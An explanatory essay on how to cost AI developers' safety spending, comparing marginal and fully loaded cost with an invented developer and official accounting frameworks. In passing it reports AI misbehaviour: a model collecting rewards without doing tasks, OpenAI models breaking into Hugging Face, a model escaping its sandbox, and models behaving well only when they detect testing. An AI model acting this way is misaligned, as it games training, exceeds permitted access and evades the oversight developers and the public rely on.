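# Counting what AI developers spend on safety: marginal and fully loaded cost

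## Why one transfer of engineers can cost almost nothing or hundreds of millions

Companies that develop advanced AI models spend money on safety. They test whether a model could help someone do harm, train it to behave as they intend, guard it against theft and monitor what it does once people use it. The measured size of that spending depends on the counting method, most of all when a company uses redirected resources, meaning staff or computing power that it already pays for and moves from other work to safety.

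Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, announced such a move on 30 November 2026. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders, would follow while pre-training of the next model was delayed by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Inference means running the finished model, and alignment means trying to make its behaviour match what people want.

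Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the transfer in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company had taken voluntarily in the same direction. Press accounts of the transfer differ slightly. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, described a plan to move "engineers", while Mathur described a move of "employees" that was already under way. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* quotes the essay, in French, as saying more than 100 "people". These differences affect a cost estimate because engineers and administrators cost different amounts, and a planned transfer takes up no staff time until it happens.

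Mathur and Deutscher give no dollar figure for the move, and neither do the wire stories that Scripps News and WSOC-TV carried. The transfer itself leaves payroll unchanged, so it seems to have cost nothing. But more than 100 technical people would now be spending their days on safety, and their pay, stock and office space come to a great deal of money. Someone who asked what Anthropic spends on safety would expect the answer to include them.

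Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a comparable move, a company-wide effort that began in early April. Roughly 150 product engineers went to work on security, reliability and privacy. Researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

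Estimating the cost of a transfer requires knowing how long it lasts as well as how many people move. The spring transfer involved 150 engineers, more than the 100 or so people Anthropic added in November, but it may turn out to involve less total work. If all 150 stayed for three months, which is probably generous, they did 37.5 engineer-years of work. If 100 people stay for a whole year, they do 100 engineer-years.

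Headcounts from different announcements also can't simply be added up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Adding that number to the November ones gives more than 250 extra people working on safety, but according to Anthropic, most of the spring teams had met their conditions for going back months before. Mathur mentions no return date for the November group.

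Some redirected work involves no transfer. In April Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains its models, for roughly a month, and asked the staff who owned them to test and repair them in the meantime. The staff could do this without changing teams, so a count of transfers would miss their work, though a careful costing should include at least part of it.

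### The terms

The example of one engineer makes the terms easier to keep straight. She works on a pre-training team, and her employer spends $1.0m a year on her salary, benefits and stock awards. On 1 July, it moves her to a team that monitors models.

*Overhead* is the cost that many activities share, such as offices, management and internal tools. Her share is $0.2m a year, including rent for her desk space. The *fully loaded cost* of an activity is the whole cost of the resources it uses, whether or not the company would have paid it anyway. It consists of pay, benefits, stock awards and a share of overhead. Her six months of monitoring have a fully loaded cost of $0.6m, half of her annual $1.2m.

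The *baseline* is what the company would have done and spent without the safety decision. In her case, the most likely baseline is that she would have stayed in pre-training on the same pay. *Marginal cost*, also called incremental cost, is spending that would not have occurred without the decision. The company would pay her the same either way, so the marginal cost of moving her is zero. If it hires someone to fill her old post, the marginal cost is whatever that hire adds to its spending.

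Marginal cost therefore depends on what would have happened without the transfer, which nobody can observe. Suppose the employer had been about to close the engineer's old team and dismiss her. Moving her to monitoring then keeps a salary that would otherwise have ended, so the marginal cost is roughly her whole pay for as long as she stays. She would do the same monitoring work if the employer had planned to keep her on the old team.

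Anthropic is growing so fast that its payroll alone can't show which new engineers replaced people who moved to safety and which would have been hired anyway. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives the company roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number just months earlier. A hiring plan from before the decision to move engineers might show the difference. A plan reconstructed afterwards is much weaker evidence, because by then the company knows which answer it prefers.

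A *sunk cost* is money that the company has already spent, or can no longer avoid spending, when it makes a decision. The fee it once paid a recruiter to find the engineer is sunk. Her salary is not sunk, even though the company already pays it, because the company could stop. Her salary drops out of the marginal cost when the baseline includes it too. If she was about to lose her job, the baseline does not include her future salary, so keeping her costs the company extra.

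Anthropic's August post gives an example involving computing power. In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was collecting rewards without doing the tasks. The computing for those three days was already a sunk cost. The decision added the computing and time needed to train again from an earlier point. If Anthropic did the new training on machines it was already paying for, even that added little or nothing to its bills, and the opportunity cost was whatever else those machines would have done.

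That last kind of cost is an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use that the company gives up. Here, it is what the engineer would have contributed to the next model between July and December. The company's accounts don't record it. It can be far larger than her pay if she was the only person who understood some part of the training system, or close to nothing if her old team had run out of useful work for her.

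### What the person asking wants to know

"What did it cost?" can stand for any of three questions:

1. How much does the company devote to safety?
2. How much more did it spend because of this decision?
3. What did the business give up?

Fully loaded cost is the right measure for a regulator comparing developers, or a researcher who wants to know whether a company's safety effort is in proportion to its size, because both are asking how much the company devotes to safety. The pay of engineers who transfer to safety belongs in that figure, despite the usual objection that they were already on the payroll and counting them inflates it. The engineers who stayed in pre-training were already on the payroll too, and nobody treats pre-training as free. If a company includes pay and overhead in the cost of its other activities, it has to do the same for safety, or the costs can't be compared.

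A finance director drawing up next year's budget needs the marginal cost, which is how much more the company will spend. A fully loaded figure would mislead her into setting aside money for salaries that are already in the budget. Outsiders also need the marginal cost to test a claim of *new* spending. If outsiders saw only fully loaded figures, a company could move the same people back and forth every few quarters and announce a large sum each time without spending anything extra.

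Marginal cost can also be misleading. If a company moves its best people from its most profitable project to safety work and hires nobody to replace them, the marginal cost is zero, even though the company may have made a considerable sacrifice. Neither marginal nor fully loaded cost includes what the business gave up.

There are hints about the size of Anthropic's sacrifice but no measurement. Amodei wrote that the company had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The CNN story on Scripps News quotes him on "costly delays" from the setback in launching models. He is well placed to know, but he also has strong reason to present the sacrifice as large, and he attaches no amount to either phrase. The August post is more concrete, reporting that most new product features stopped for part of the spring. But what those features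 would have earned is guesswork, probably even for Anthropic.

The other measures in the November announcement show that some safety decisions appear in a developer's accounts much more clearly than others. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which takes equipment and engineers' hours that an accountant can count. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Waiting needs hardly any staff or machines. Its main effect is to delay research by two weeks, which the accounts don't record, so marginal and fully loaded costings would both come out close to zero.

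Anthropic's share price can't be used to measure what the transfer cost. The shares had traded publicly for only eleven days when the essay appeared, and they rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Investors were also reacting to everything else they learned that day, so the rise doesn't show that they thought Anthropic gained from the transfer. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion. A cost of $300m would be about 0.02% of that, far too little to detect within a 15.9% rise.

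### The invented developer

Costing a transfer from start to finish requires pay scales, overhead, computing bills and a hiring plan. The accounts of Anthropic's transfers include none of these, so the worked example from here on uses an invented developer with round numbers. It has 2,000 technical staff, which is a realistic size given that Observer puts Anthropic at about 2,300 employees of all kinds at the end of 2025.

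| The invented developer | |
|---|---|
| **Before the decision** | |
| Research and development expense, per year | $10bn |
| – computing power | $7bn |
| – staff | $2.4bn |
| – other | $0.6bn |
| Technical staff | 2,000 |
| Fully loaded cost per person, per year | $1.2m |
| – pay, benefits and stock awards | $1.0m |
| – overhead | $0.2m |
| Technical staff already on safety work | 120 |
| Share of research compute already on safety work | 3% |
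| **The decision, at mid-year** | |
| Engineers who move to safety work | 100 |
| Share of research compute that moves to safety work | 5% |
| Replacement hires | 20 |
| Extra computing power that it rents for safety work | $30m |

The $7bn covers the computing power the developer uses for research and development (research compute), but not what it uses to serve customers. The staff line is 2,000 people at $1.2m each. The 5% is a share of all research compute, so safety work rises from 3% to 8%, while the number of technical staff on safety rises from 120 to 220. The $30m is the whole rental bill for the second half of the year and is on top of the $7bn.

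This invented example uses a simple baseline. Without the decision, the 100 engineers and the 5% of computing power would have stayed on their old work, and the developer would have hired none of the 20 replacements and rented nothing. A real company would have to justify each of these assumptions. The financial year is the calendar year, so everything in the lower part of the table affects six months of the accounts.

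For that year, the decision changes the developer's safety spending by $42m at marginal cost and by $265m fully loaded. Both figures are correct, though the second is more than six times the first. The ratio could easily have been higher. If the developer had hired nobody and rented nothing, the marginal cost would have been about zero, while the fully loaded cost would still have been above $200m.

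A developer that wants credit for its safety effort is likely to quote $265m, but to quote $42m when talking to shareholders who worry about costs. Either number can mislead without being false. It is wrong to call the $265m "new spending", because the developer would have spent most of it anyway. It is also wrong to call it the developer's total spending on safety, because it leaves out the 120 people and the 3% of computing power already devoted to safety before the decision. The $42m gives little indication of the size of the effort, in which 100 engineers changed jobs.

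Neither number includes what the developer gave up. Eighty of the 100 posts the engineers left stay empty, and the research that would have run on the redirected computing power is delayed or never happens.

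## Deciding which work counts as safety

The $265m figure for the invented developer counts everything the 100 engineers and the redirected computing power do after the move as safety work. Suppose 40 of the engineers go to information security, and a sceptical reader doesn't regard guarding a company's own secrets as safety. Forty people for half a year cost $24m at the fully loaded rate, so the total falls to $241m. The computing power makes up far more of the total, at $175m (5% of $7bn, for half a year). If the engineers use it to train a model that is both safer and better at its job, someone has to decide whether to count all, part or none of the training as safety, and that decision matters much more than getting the salaries exactly right.

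A company therefore has to decide which work counts as safety before it calculates the cost. If it decides afterwards, it will already know how each choice changes the total. Its ledgers won't show which work was safety work either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Because the same chips can run any of this work, whoever submits a job has to label it at the time, following a written rule.

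The definition of safety can largely determine what gets counted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort research papers into AI safety, AI ethics and general machine learning, and calls the definitions it gave the model its "main design decision". It adopted the narrow meaning of safety that prevails among leading developers, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It put discrimination and privacy loss under ethics, and acknowledges that its result "race research is classified as ethics" therefore follows partly from the definitions. The International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 29 governments, uses the broader categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A developer could probably count its bias testers as safety staff under the broad meaning but not the narrow one.

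### The contested kinds of work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) limits technical safety research to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". More than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed, so this is about as close to an agreed definition as the field has. But a lot of work makes a model both more trustworthy and more powerful.

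Alignment research has the strongest case for being counted as safety work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists it among the field's key interventions, along with interpretability and control, which means constraining harmful behaviour. But alignment also has commercial value, because people will pay for a model that does what they want. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) counts training on human feedback as an alignment mechanism, and developers use the same technique to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A company selling agents for office work would pay for a good deal of that training even if it didn't care about safety. Research into whether a model hides its aims is much easier to defend as safety work than another round of tuning for helpfulness.

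Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is easier to count as safety work. It might expose a model that behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. Casper and colleagues report that this problem has already undermined some evaluations. The argument for leaving interpretability out is that engineers could also use the findings to fix weaknesses in a product. That argument isn't strong at present, because a company that only wanted a better product would usually find cheaper ways to get one.

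Dangerous-capability tests should count as safety work because their purpose is to find out whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a weapon or break into a network. The results help decide whether a company can release a system that cost billions. The tests should count even though laws and the company's own promises already require much of the testing, and a hard hacking test also measures programming skill, so the sales team can cite the results. A general capability benchmark that the company would run anyway should stay out, even if the safety team runs it.

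An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, so monitoring it and being able to stop it are among the most direct kinds of safety work. But customers want this too. Casper and colleagues call reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, and call progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A company can use the same logs to detect a rogue action and to find ordinary mistakes, such as an error in an invoice. A sensible split would count the alarms and the people who respond to them as safety spending, and leave out the logging that the company needs to run the service at all.

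Misuse filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block some of them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* treats content filters as a safety mechanism but places misuse where safety and security overlap. The case for counting a filter as safety work is obvious when it blocks bomb-making instructions, but weaker when it blocks spam accounts, which mostly protects the company's revenue. Because filters run whenever customers use the model, much of their cost falls under serving customers, and an estimate that covers only research will miss it.

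Information security is the hardest kind of work to classify. A thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards, so guarding the model protects the public as well as the owner. But any company with secrets worth billions buys security. Anthropic, on its page of voluntary commitments, invites outsiders to report "potential security vulnerabilities and other safety issues", which treats security as a kind of safety. *Mind the Gap!* treats security as a related field. One workable test is whether a measure goes beyond what a software company would buy if it had equally valuable secrets but no dangerous models.

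Privacy has a weaker claim to count as safety. Models can leak personal details, and an agent may read someone's whole inbox, but data protection law also binds ordinary consumer businesses. A costing must separate two meanings of reliability. One is keeping the servers running, which is ordinary product quality. The other is keeping a model's behaviour sound in conditions its training didn't cover, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* counts as safety under the name of robustness, though customers want it too.

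### Three rules for work with two purposes

Training that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest work to classify. Excluding it from a costing omits safeguards that developers build into the model itself, but including all of it means that almost any improvement in a model's behaviour can count as safety. Commercial value is not a reliable test of whether a project counts, because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

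A company can choose among three rules for counting a project's cost as safety spending. Under *primary purpose*, it counts the whole cost if the project is mainly for safety, and none of it otherwise. Under *proportional counting*, it counts a stated fraction of the cost. Under *extra cost*, it compares the project with a similar design that has no safety requirements, and counts only the difference in cost.

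A training project might cost $50m if the developer cared only about usefulness. If safety requirements, such as filtering the training data and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, add 20% to the cost, the developer pays $60m.

| Rule | What the developer decides | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | The project is mainly meant to produce a more useful model | $0 |
| Primary purpose | The project is mainly meant to produce a safer model | $60m |
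| Proportional counting | 30% of the work serves safety | $18m |
| Extra cost | The design without safety requirements would cost $50m | $10m |

The 20% applies to the cost of the cheaper design. If the final bill were $50m, the cheaper design would cost $41.7m and the extra cost would be $8.3m, rather than the $10m found by taking 20% of the final bill.

Primary purpose is the easiest rule to check, since an auditor can read the project proposal. But a small difference in judgement can decide whether the whole $60m counts as safety spending. A developer that ran ten such projects, each mainly for usefulness, would also report none of the $100m it spent on safety requirements, though it could report all of it by organising the same work as ten separate safety projects.

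Proportional counting avoids that sudden jump, but its result depends on where the fraction comes from. The 30% in the table is invented. A real developer could base the fraction on the share of computing hours or staff time that went into safety training, if it recorded them during the project. A manager's estimate after the project would rest mostly on opinion.

Counting the extra cost suits the example best, because the developer would have trained the model anyway and the safety requirements changed how it was trained. But nobody built the cheaper design, so its cost has to be estimated. The rule also gives an odd result when a safety measure happens to save money, because the extra cost is then negative, however much good the measure does. A pure interpretability project doesn't require estimating the cost of a cheaper design, because it has no non-safety version. The alternative is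 no project at all, so the whole cost counts.

Extra cost is the difference in cost between two designs of a project, whereas marginal cost is the difference a decision makes to the company's spending. If the additional $10m of training runs on machines that the developer would have rented anyway, the project has an extra cost of $10m and a marginal cost of about zero.

### How official statistics draw the line

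Government statisticians face the same difficulty when they measure research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring research and development, counts an activity only if it passes five tests. The activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, meaning planned and budgeted. It must also produce results that others could use or reproduce.

The OECD uses different rules for different kinds of mixed work. It counts a pilot plant as research as long as research is the plant's primary purpose, even if the operator sells the output. It counts industrial design needed for research but not design for production. The first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers may consist almost entirely of existing technology and provide an ordinary service from the start, so the OECD counts "only the additional costs" of its experimental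 nature. A developer could also use several rules, which would work better than applying one to everything. It could classify research projects by primary purpose, use recorded time for staff who divide their week, and count only the extra cost of large training runs.

The OECD settles some boundaries by convention. Drug companies test new medicines on volunteers in standard phases, and the OECD lets statisticians treat the first three as research so that countries' figures are comparable. The fourth phase, after approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. AI companies could similarly agree to count all dangerous-capability testing before release as safety work, which would avoid much of the argument about motives.

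A developer counting safety spending shouldn't adopt all of the OECD manual's exclusions. The manual leaves out routine tests "even if undertaken by R&D personnel", along with standard methods of encryption and routine compliance with regulations. That makes sense for research, since the thousandth run of a test adds little to knowledge. But a routine test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may still stop a dangerous release, so it belongs in safety spending, though not in safety research. Developers should state which of the two a published figure measures.

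Environmental accounts are a closer match, because they measure spending on protection. *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, covers activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution and other damage to the environment. Energy saving counts only to the extent that it is mainly meant to protect the environment. The handbook excludes work that benefits the environment but mainly serves a firm's own technical, hygiene, safety or security needs. By the same reasoning, a developer's ordinary information security would not count as safety spending.

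Environmental statistics also separate two ways of cutting pollution. A factory can fit *end-of-pipe* equipment, such as a chimney filter, which catches pollution after it is made. Or it can install *integrated technology*, a process that makes less pollution. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure in Member States* distinguished the two in figures for 1988 to 1996. According to Statbel, Belgium's statistical office, the country's mining and manufacturing firms invested €402m in environmental protection in 2019. Integrated technology made up 62% of this, so a count of only end-of-pipe equipment would have missed about €250m.

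In environmental accounting terms, a misuse filter is end-of-pipe equipment, while removing dangerous material from the training data and training a model to refuse are integrated technology. The filter may have its own engineers and its own bill, but the cost of safer training is mixed with other costs. If a costing counts only what is easy to separate, a developer that replaces filters with safer training will appear to cut its safety spending. The EU definition in *Investment in equipment and plant linked to cleaner technologies ("integrated technology")*, from Spain's statistical office (INE), covers equipment "or parts thereof", so a statistician can count the cleaner part of a furnace without counting the whole furnace. The part is still hard to price because few furnace invoices list it separately.

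Even a rough boundary is useful once everyone applies it. The European Environment Agency, for example, can report that EU spending on environmental protection rose from €352bn in 2018 to €367bn in 2024 but fell as a share of GDP, to 2.0%. Nobody can yet produce a similar series for AI safety spending.

Aid agencies use labels instead. The *Rio markers* identify projects that serve the UN conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. Under the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), officials give a project 2 ("principal") if the donor would not have funded it without the environmental goal. They give it 1 ("significant") if the goal shaped the project but its main aims are different, and 0 if the project does not target the goal in any significant way. They judge the purpose stated in the project's documents, not its results,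 so a plan to help clinics treat diseases that climate change is spreading can earn a climate score only if it mentions climate.

The "but for" question works well for AI projects because it is about the reason for the spending, but the exclusions fit them poorly. A project normally scores 0 if it only limits its own environmental damage or obeys local environmental law. Most of an AI developer's safety work limits the damage its own models could cause, so the same exclusion would remove most of the total.

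The markers also don't measure money. The OECD explains that a score applies to the whole project, including parts less related to climate. Yet Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* notes that 18 of 23 respondents to a 2022 OECD survey based their climate finance reports to the UN climate convention on the markers. AI companies could make the same mistake by tagging projects as safety-relevant and then adding up their entire budgets. They could also count projects with more than one tag twice. To avoid this when totaling its climate aid, the OECD adds projects for limiting climate change to projects for adapting to it, then subtracts those that carry both labels. A developer would have to make the same correction for a project that it tagged as both interpretability and monitoring.

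### Safety embedded across teams

AI companies object to all such counts on the grounds that safety is part of everyone's work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, includes responses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to an outside estimate of their safety staff. All three called the estimate too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said that safety was embedded in every key team and "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate fell materially short of the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". OpenAI described large and growing teams, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team contributing across the company.

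An engineer on a pre-training team who removes dangerous material from the data is doing safety work, but an organisation chart won't show it. If her employer moved her to a safety department just so that her work could be counted, the model might end up less safe.

Olson objected that the companies gave outsiders no figures to use instead. But a figure alone wouldn't have helped much. If safety is part of everyone's job and there is no rule for which part counts, safety shares of 5% and 50% are equally consistent with that claim, and outsiders can't check either.

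Statisticians do count work that is embedded in other work. University lecturers teach and do research in the same buildings, often in the same week, and the OECD tells statisticians to exclude the time that staff spend on tasks unrelated to research. Anthropic's phrase about people "whose day job is reducing risks" amounts to a partial primary-purpose rule for staff. To complete the rule, the company would have to define such a day job in writing, apply the definition to every team and keep the resulting list for someone to inspect.

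### Reporting three lines

Readers will still disagree about whether security, privacy and dual-purpose training count as safety. A developer can let them decide what to include by reporting the three on separate lines and counting each hour of work or computing on only one line.

| Line | Work it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Core safety | Alignment research, interpretability, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring of agents for harmful actions, filters against serious misuse | Primary purpose, with recorded hours for staff who divide their time |
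| Dual-purpose | Training that makes a model both safer and more useful, robustness of the model's behaviour | Extra cost, or a stated fraction if the developer can't estimate a comparable design |
| Security and compliance | Protection of models and data, privacy, audits, certificates, regulatory filings | Primary purpose, leaving out office IT and the work of keeping servers running |

A dangerous-capability test stays in the core line even where a law requires it. Otherwise, a new law making testing compulsory would reduce reported core spending. The compliance line covers paperwork, including certification to standards such as the international standard for AI management systems, which Anthropic reports having met.

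The lines would change how some announcements look. Anthropic's spring transfer put engineers on security, reliability and privacy. Most of their work would count as security and compliance, some of the reliability work might count as dual-purpose or not at all, and perhaps none of the engineers' work would be core. The November transfer went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so a larger part of it should be core, but no one could know how much unless Anthropic published the split.

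The invented developer is a simpler case because its 100 engineers, the computing power it redirects and the extra capacity it rents all go to core work. The $42m and the $265m therefore both belong in the first line.

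## Calculating the marginal cost

The $42m marginal cost of the invented developer's decision consists of $12m for staff and $30m for rented computing power. Both come from the same subtraction:

*marginal cost = spending with the decision − spending in the baseline*

The company can look up its spending with the decision in its ledger. Spending in the baseline never happened, so someone has to estimate it, and most arguments about a marginal cost are really about that estimate. It helps to work in a fixed order, so that the baseline is on paper before anyone knows the answer:

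1. State the decision and its date. "We are putting more into safety" is too vague to cost, but "100 engineers move to core safety work on 1 July" is fine.
2. Write the baseline, and note which documents support it.
3. List what changed, such as hires, recruiters' fees, bonuses, contractors and equipment.
4. Price only the differences. Anything that costs the same with and without the decision drops out, however large it is.
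5. Record when each difference ends.

The list should also include savings, which are easy to forget. If the developer cancels a $3m contract because the engineers who needed it have moved, the marginal cost falls by $3m.

### Staff costs at the invented developer

The invented developer's decision took effect at mid-year, so the comparison covers July to December.

| July to December | With the decision | Baseline | Difference |
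|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the 100 redirected engineers | $50m | $50m | $0 |
| Pay of the other 1,900 technical staff | $950m | $950m | $0 |
| Pay of the 20 replacement hires | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Recruiting | $2m | $0 | $2m |
| **Total** | **$1,012m** | **$1,000m** | **$12m** |

The redirected engineers add nothing to the marginal cost, because the developer would have paid them the same $50m if they had stayed in their old teams. If it had given each of them a $50,000 bonus for moving, the bonuses would have added $5m.

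The 20 replacements do no safety work. They fill posts in the teams that the engineers left, so the whole $12m is spent on ordinary model development. It is still a cost of the safety decision, because the developer would not otherwise have hired them.

The table counts each replacement at $1.0m a year, not the fully loaded $1.2m, because the other $0.2m is overhead that the developer would have paid anyway. If the developer had to lease another floor to seat the replacements, the marginal cost would include the lease. The table also assumes that all 20 started on 1 July, which would not happen in practice. If they had started on 1 October, their pay for the year would have been $5m and the total $7m.

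The developer refilled only a fifth of the posts. If it had refilled all 100 on the same terms, the staff figure would have been $60m, the same as the fully loaded cost of the engineers who moved. The two figures match exactly only because the numbers are round, but marginal and fully loaded cost are close when a company replaces everyone it moves.

At a real company, it can be hard to tell which hires are replacements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. Some of the rise came from new hires and some from researchers who switched from other work. OpenAI doesn't give the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra work added to its payroll. The growth also sped up after July, when OpenAI responded to an incident in which its models had broken into the AI company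 Hugging Face. To cost that response alone, an analyst would have to treat the growth before July as the baseline and count only the work beyond it.

Anthropic is an even harder case. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus for its stock market listing, puts its headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September. If it had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, it added more than 300 a month. At that rate, hiring 100 replacements would take only nine or ten days.

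The last step, recording when the differences end, affects the marginal cost beyond the first year. If the invented developer keeps its 20 replacements and would never otherwise have hired them, they cost $20m in the following year. If it had planned to hire 20 such people that January anyway, the decision only brought the hiring forward by six months. The developer then spends $12m more this year and $2m less next year, because it has already done the recruiting, so the marginal cost over the two years is $10m.

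The cost may also continue after the engineers return to their old teams. If all 100 go back to pre-training in January and the replacements stay, the payroll is still 20 people above the baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

The $12m depends on the assumption that the developer would have hired nobody in the second half of the year. If it had instead been adding 40 technical staff at the start of each half-year, with constant pay and recruiting costs of $0.1m a head, the cost of the same decision would vary widely with the choice of baseline.

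| Baseline for July to December | Staff spending in the baseline | Marginal staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| No hiring after June | $1,000m | $12m |
| Same spending as in the second half of last year | $984m | $28m |
| An approved plan that already included 15 of the 20 hires | $1,009m | $3m |
| The growth trend, with 40 more people | $1,024m | −$12m |
| A law that would have forced the same move and hires on 1 October | $1,007m | $5m |

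Using last year's budget as the baseline attributes a year of ordinary growth to the safety decision. Here that more than doubles the calculated marginal cost, and for a company growing as fast as Anthropic the result would be absurd. This baseline is popular because the figures exist and auditors have checked them.

The growth trend errs in the other direction. Its figure of −$12m implies that moving 100 engineers to safety saved money. That could be true if the move led the developer to hire fewer people, but more likely hiring slowed for an unrelated reason. A trend is worth using only when there is no plan and growth has been steady for years.

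An approved plan is usually the best starting point, because it predates the decision, somebody signed it, and it shows which posts the company was about to fill. But managers often ask for more posts than they expect to get, and a plan from January may be badly out of date by July. A company that expects outsiders to judge its safety effort could also plan low on purpose, so that any later increase looks generous. An honest preparer would correct the plan for whatever the company already knew on the day of the decision, and record the corrections.

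The hardest adjustment is for work that competitors, customers or the law would have forced the company to do. For example, Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei called this scale representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If he is right, a company in Anthropic's position would probably have had to do much of that repair work anyway, and that labour belongs in the baseline. More generally, thezvi thinks, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that circumstances sometimes force the company's choices in ways that are not obvious from outside.

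OpenAI's changes last summer are a clearer case of pressure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI would have spent something extra on security after an event like that, whatever its principles were, so a baseline in which it carried on as before isn't believable. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its own delay in November, so a business-as-usual baseline is easier to defend there.

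Two companies doing identical work have different marginal costs if one of them had no choice. This can seem unfair, but marginal cost is meant to count only the spending that a company's decision adds. If a law forces the move in October, the decision adds only three months of extra pay.

The marginal cost depends so much on the baseline that a single figure gives a false sense of precision. If the invented developer's plan is ambiguous about the 15 hires, "$3m to $12m, depending on whether we would have filled those posts anyway" is a better answer than either number alone.

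### How others have done it

The US military already pays its soldiers, so it has the same problem of deciding which costs of an operation are extra. The form in the Department of Defense's *Contingency Operations Cost Report* (2005) covers only incremental costs. Its lines for military personnel include the pay of reservists called to active duty, danger pay, family separation allowances and hardship pay. A regular soldier's basic salary is not incremental, because the Pentagon pays it in peacetime too.

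The categories apply fairly well to AI developers. Redirected engineers are like regular soldiers, replacement hires are like reservists, and a bonus for moving is like hardship pay. The form also has lines for maintenance and for replacing reserve stocks, costs that may come well after the operation that caused them. A developer's equivalent might be the overtime needed to catch up on a neglected product.

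The form has a monthly and a cumulative column for each line, so a reader can see when a cost starts and stops. This only works while the definitions stay the same. The Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation Volume 12, Chapter 23* (2007) revised the definition of incremental costs and added instructions on accurate reporting. Anyone adding up an operation's costs from before and after that revision would have to check that the totals were comparable. The department's later *DoD 7000.14-R Financial Management Regulation Volume 12, Chapter 23* (2017) also explained the cost categories and directed staff to a standard estimating tool.

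The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that supports environmental projects in developing countries, uses marginal cost to decide how much to pay. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, the fund adopted an approach in 1994 under which it covers the incremental cost of turning a project with national or local benefits into one with global environmental benefits. Suppose a country plans a $100m coal power station, and a wind farm that would supply the same electricity costs $130m. The fund could pay the extra $30m, because the rest of the world gains from the lower emissions. If the country was going to build the wind farm anyway, the incremental cost is zero.

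In the GEF's *Guidelines for Project Financing*, the first step is to establish the baseline project, before anyone proposes a project for funding. The baseline consists of the activities already under way or planned without the fund's money. The applicant can also estimate the environmental losses expected if the fund does nothing. An AI developer could similarly record what it would have spent anyway and which safety work would have gone undone.

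The GEF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the principle was valid, but that in practice assessing and reporting incremental costs "does not add any value" to designing or carrying out projects. Countries and the agencies' own staff were confused about how to apply the principle, even after years of work on the method, including a round of streamlining in 1997–99 (GEF Independent Evaluation Office, 2007).

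The evaluators proposed dropping the formal assessments but keeping the reasoning behind them, so each project would still have to explain what the fund's money changed. The fund's council asked for a simpler way to show the baseline and the incremental cost, and endorsed new guidelines in June 2007. In a later paper, the GEF Independent Evaluation Office still described the challenge of separating what partner agencies would have done on their own from what they did with the fund's money, and called the concept appealing but limiting.

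The fund's partners also had a reason to describe a low baseline, because the fund would then pay a larger increment. AI developers that want credit for new safety spending have the same incentive.

I expect most developers would do better with a short standing list of items that count as extra, like the Pentagon's, than with an elaborate imagined alternative for every project. The list is cruder, but an outsider can check whether a company hired 20 people or paid a bonus. Developers can add a page of explanation in the GEF style for the few items where the baseline is in real doubt.

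### What a delay costs

A company that delays a model may spend almost nothing extra and still lose a lot of income. The loss is an opportunity cost, so someone has to estimate it.

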